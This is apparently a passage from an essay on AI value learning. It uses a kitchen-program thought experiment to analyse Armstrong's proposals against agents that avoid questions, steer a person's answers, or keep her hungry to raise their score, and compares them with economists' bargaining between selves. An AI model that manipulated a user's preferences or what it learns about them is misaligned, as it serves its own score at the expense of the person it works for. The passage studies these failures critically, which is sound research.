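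If she says "soup", it will make three bowls, and if she says "curry", it will make one. So asking should be worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. But a badly designed program might use its current, uncertain values to evaluate what it will do after she answers. It then counts three soups as 1.5 and one curry as 0.5, for an average of 1, and doesn't ask.

Armstrong also finds a subtler fault in a program that does use its updated values. Suppose it can already predict that she will say "curry", but its design keeps its values split evenly between curry and soup until she says so. Asking leads to one curry, worth 1, and not asking leads to three soups, worth 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total, so the program doesn't ask and makes soup. If curry had been the easier dish, it would have put great effort into getting her to say "curry".

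His remedy resembles a rule about evidence, under which anyone who knows what they will believe tomorrow should believe it today. For any action the program might take, the probability it now gives to "she wants curry" should equal the probability it expects to give after acting. So if the program can predict her answer, it must act on that answer before she gives it.

The program can satisfy this rule and still avoid asking her. Suppose it will find out before cooking which dish is easy to make, and expects her to say she wants the hard one. Soup and curry remain equally likely, so the program satisfies the rule, but her answer would reduce its score from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong therefore requires the probabilities to balance given every fact the program might learn, including which dish is easy.

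He lists ways a program might steer what it learns, including choosing moments when people are tired or alert. A program could also choose moments when they are hungry or full. The eater's friend could have got either answer by choosing when to ask. A program that took her answers at face value could do the same, and would break the rule. To obey the rule, a program would have to allow for her hunger. But if she always says "meal" before dinner and "walk" after lunch, whatever she wants on reflection, a program that allows for this learns nothing from asking her.

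The rule also doesn't stop a program from depriving her of breakfast. A program that is certain of B's table has nothing left to learn about her, so it can't be influencing what it learns, but it still gains 3 by making her hungry. The rule addresses only the danger of misreading her, which is separate from the danger of changing her.

Armstrong also proposes an "indifferent" machine that gains nothing by causing or preventing a change in its own values. We can do something similar with breakfast by adding 3 to both sated values. A sated walk is then worth 5, the same as a hungry meal, and the program serves the right lunch in each case without gaining anything from her hunger. This uses the shift c(o) as a safeguard, not as a measure of anything about her. But the program also has no reason to relieve her hunger. If making toast lowered its score by even 0.1, it would leave her hungry.

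Some recent work on changing priorities has no such safeguard because it deals with an agent's own priorities, not someone else's. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) built an artificial agent that works out its priorities as conditions change. In one simulation it queues for food, and it may starve if it always waits its turn but loses points for morality if it pushes in. The agent samples several plausible sets of priorities and acts on the one with the highest predicted score. Penalties during training are meant to stop it from reacting to brief fluctuations. After conditions changed, it did better than agents with fixed priorities. Choosing priorities by predicted score is reasonable when the goals are the agent's own, but a kitchen program that chose an eater's priorities this way would tend to pick the ones that were easiest to satisfy.

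### Letting the selves bargain

Economists face the same choice when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. In *The view from Manywhere*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) describe a man deciding whether to have dessert at a restaurant with colleagues. He would enjoy it, but it would make him sleepy in the afternoon. His choice may depend on his mood, on what the others order, or on how near the cake is. An economist could accept whatever he chooses at the table, or work out what he would choose if nothing irrelevant swayed him. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev prefer to let his different selves settle the matter.

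His afternoon self can object that dessert will ruin his work, and his lunchtime self can object that going without will ruin the meal. If the man considers both complaints before deciding, neither self has a legitimate grievance later. Pettigrew would take a weighted sum of the selves' values, while Lecouteux and Mitrouchev let the man set the terms of the bargain between them. They suggest treating the selves as a team but don't work out the bargain formally, so their proposal, too, leaves open how much each self should count.

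They do offer a test for comparing situations. They distinguish the features of an option that influence the man, those he knows about, and those that matter to his welfare. In their example, the cake's size and its position at the front of the buffet influence him. He knows about its size and its blue plate, but hasn't noticed that it is at the front. One situation is better than another if the features that influence him without his knowledge in the first are a proper subset of those in the second. Telling him how the cake's position affects him is therefore an improvement, whether or not he then eats the cake.

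Lecouteux and Mitrouchev use "context" to mean whatever affects a choice without mattering to welfare. Hunger at noon is context when an office worker is choosing next week's snack, but not when she is choosing what to eat at noon, because it makes that food better. Their test doesn't require this distinction, because it favours making people aware of every influence. A program would tell the office worker that people order more chocolate when they are hungry, and let her decide what to order.

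This approach requires much less of the program than Armstrong's does, because the program never has to decide whether the morning self or the evening self is the real one. But the person has to imagine a state she isn't in, which people with projection bias do badly. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev concede that the outcome of the bargain will probably depend on context too. For example, an eater who negotiates after lunch will represent her hungry self's preferences poorly.

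The test counts against the kitchen program if it withholds breakfast secretly, because her hunger then influences her lunch for a reason she doesn't know. If the program tells her what it is doing and why, she can compare the two noons herself, preferably once before a meal and once after, and make her own toast if she disagrees. This wouldn't help someone who couldn't reach the toaster, such as a patient or a small child, and somebody else would still have to choose for them.
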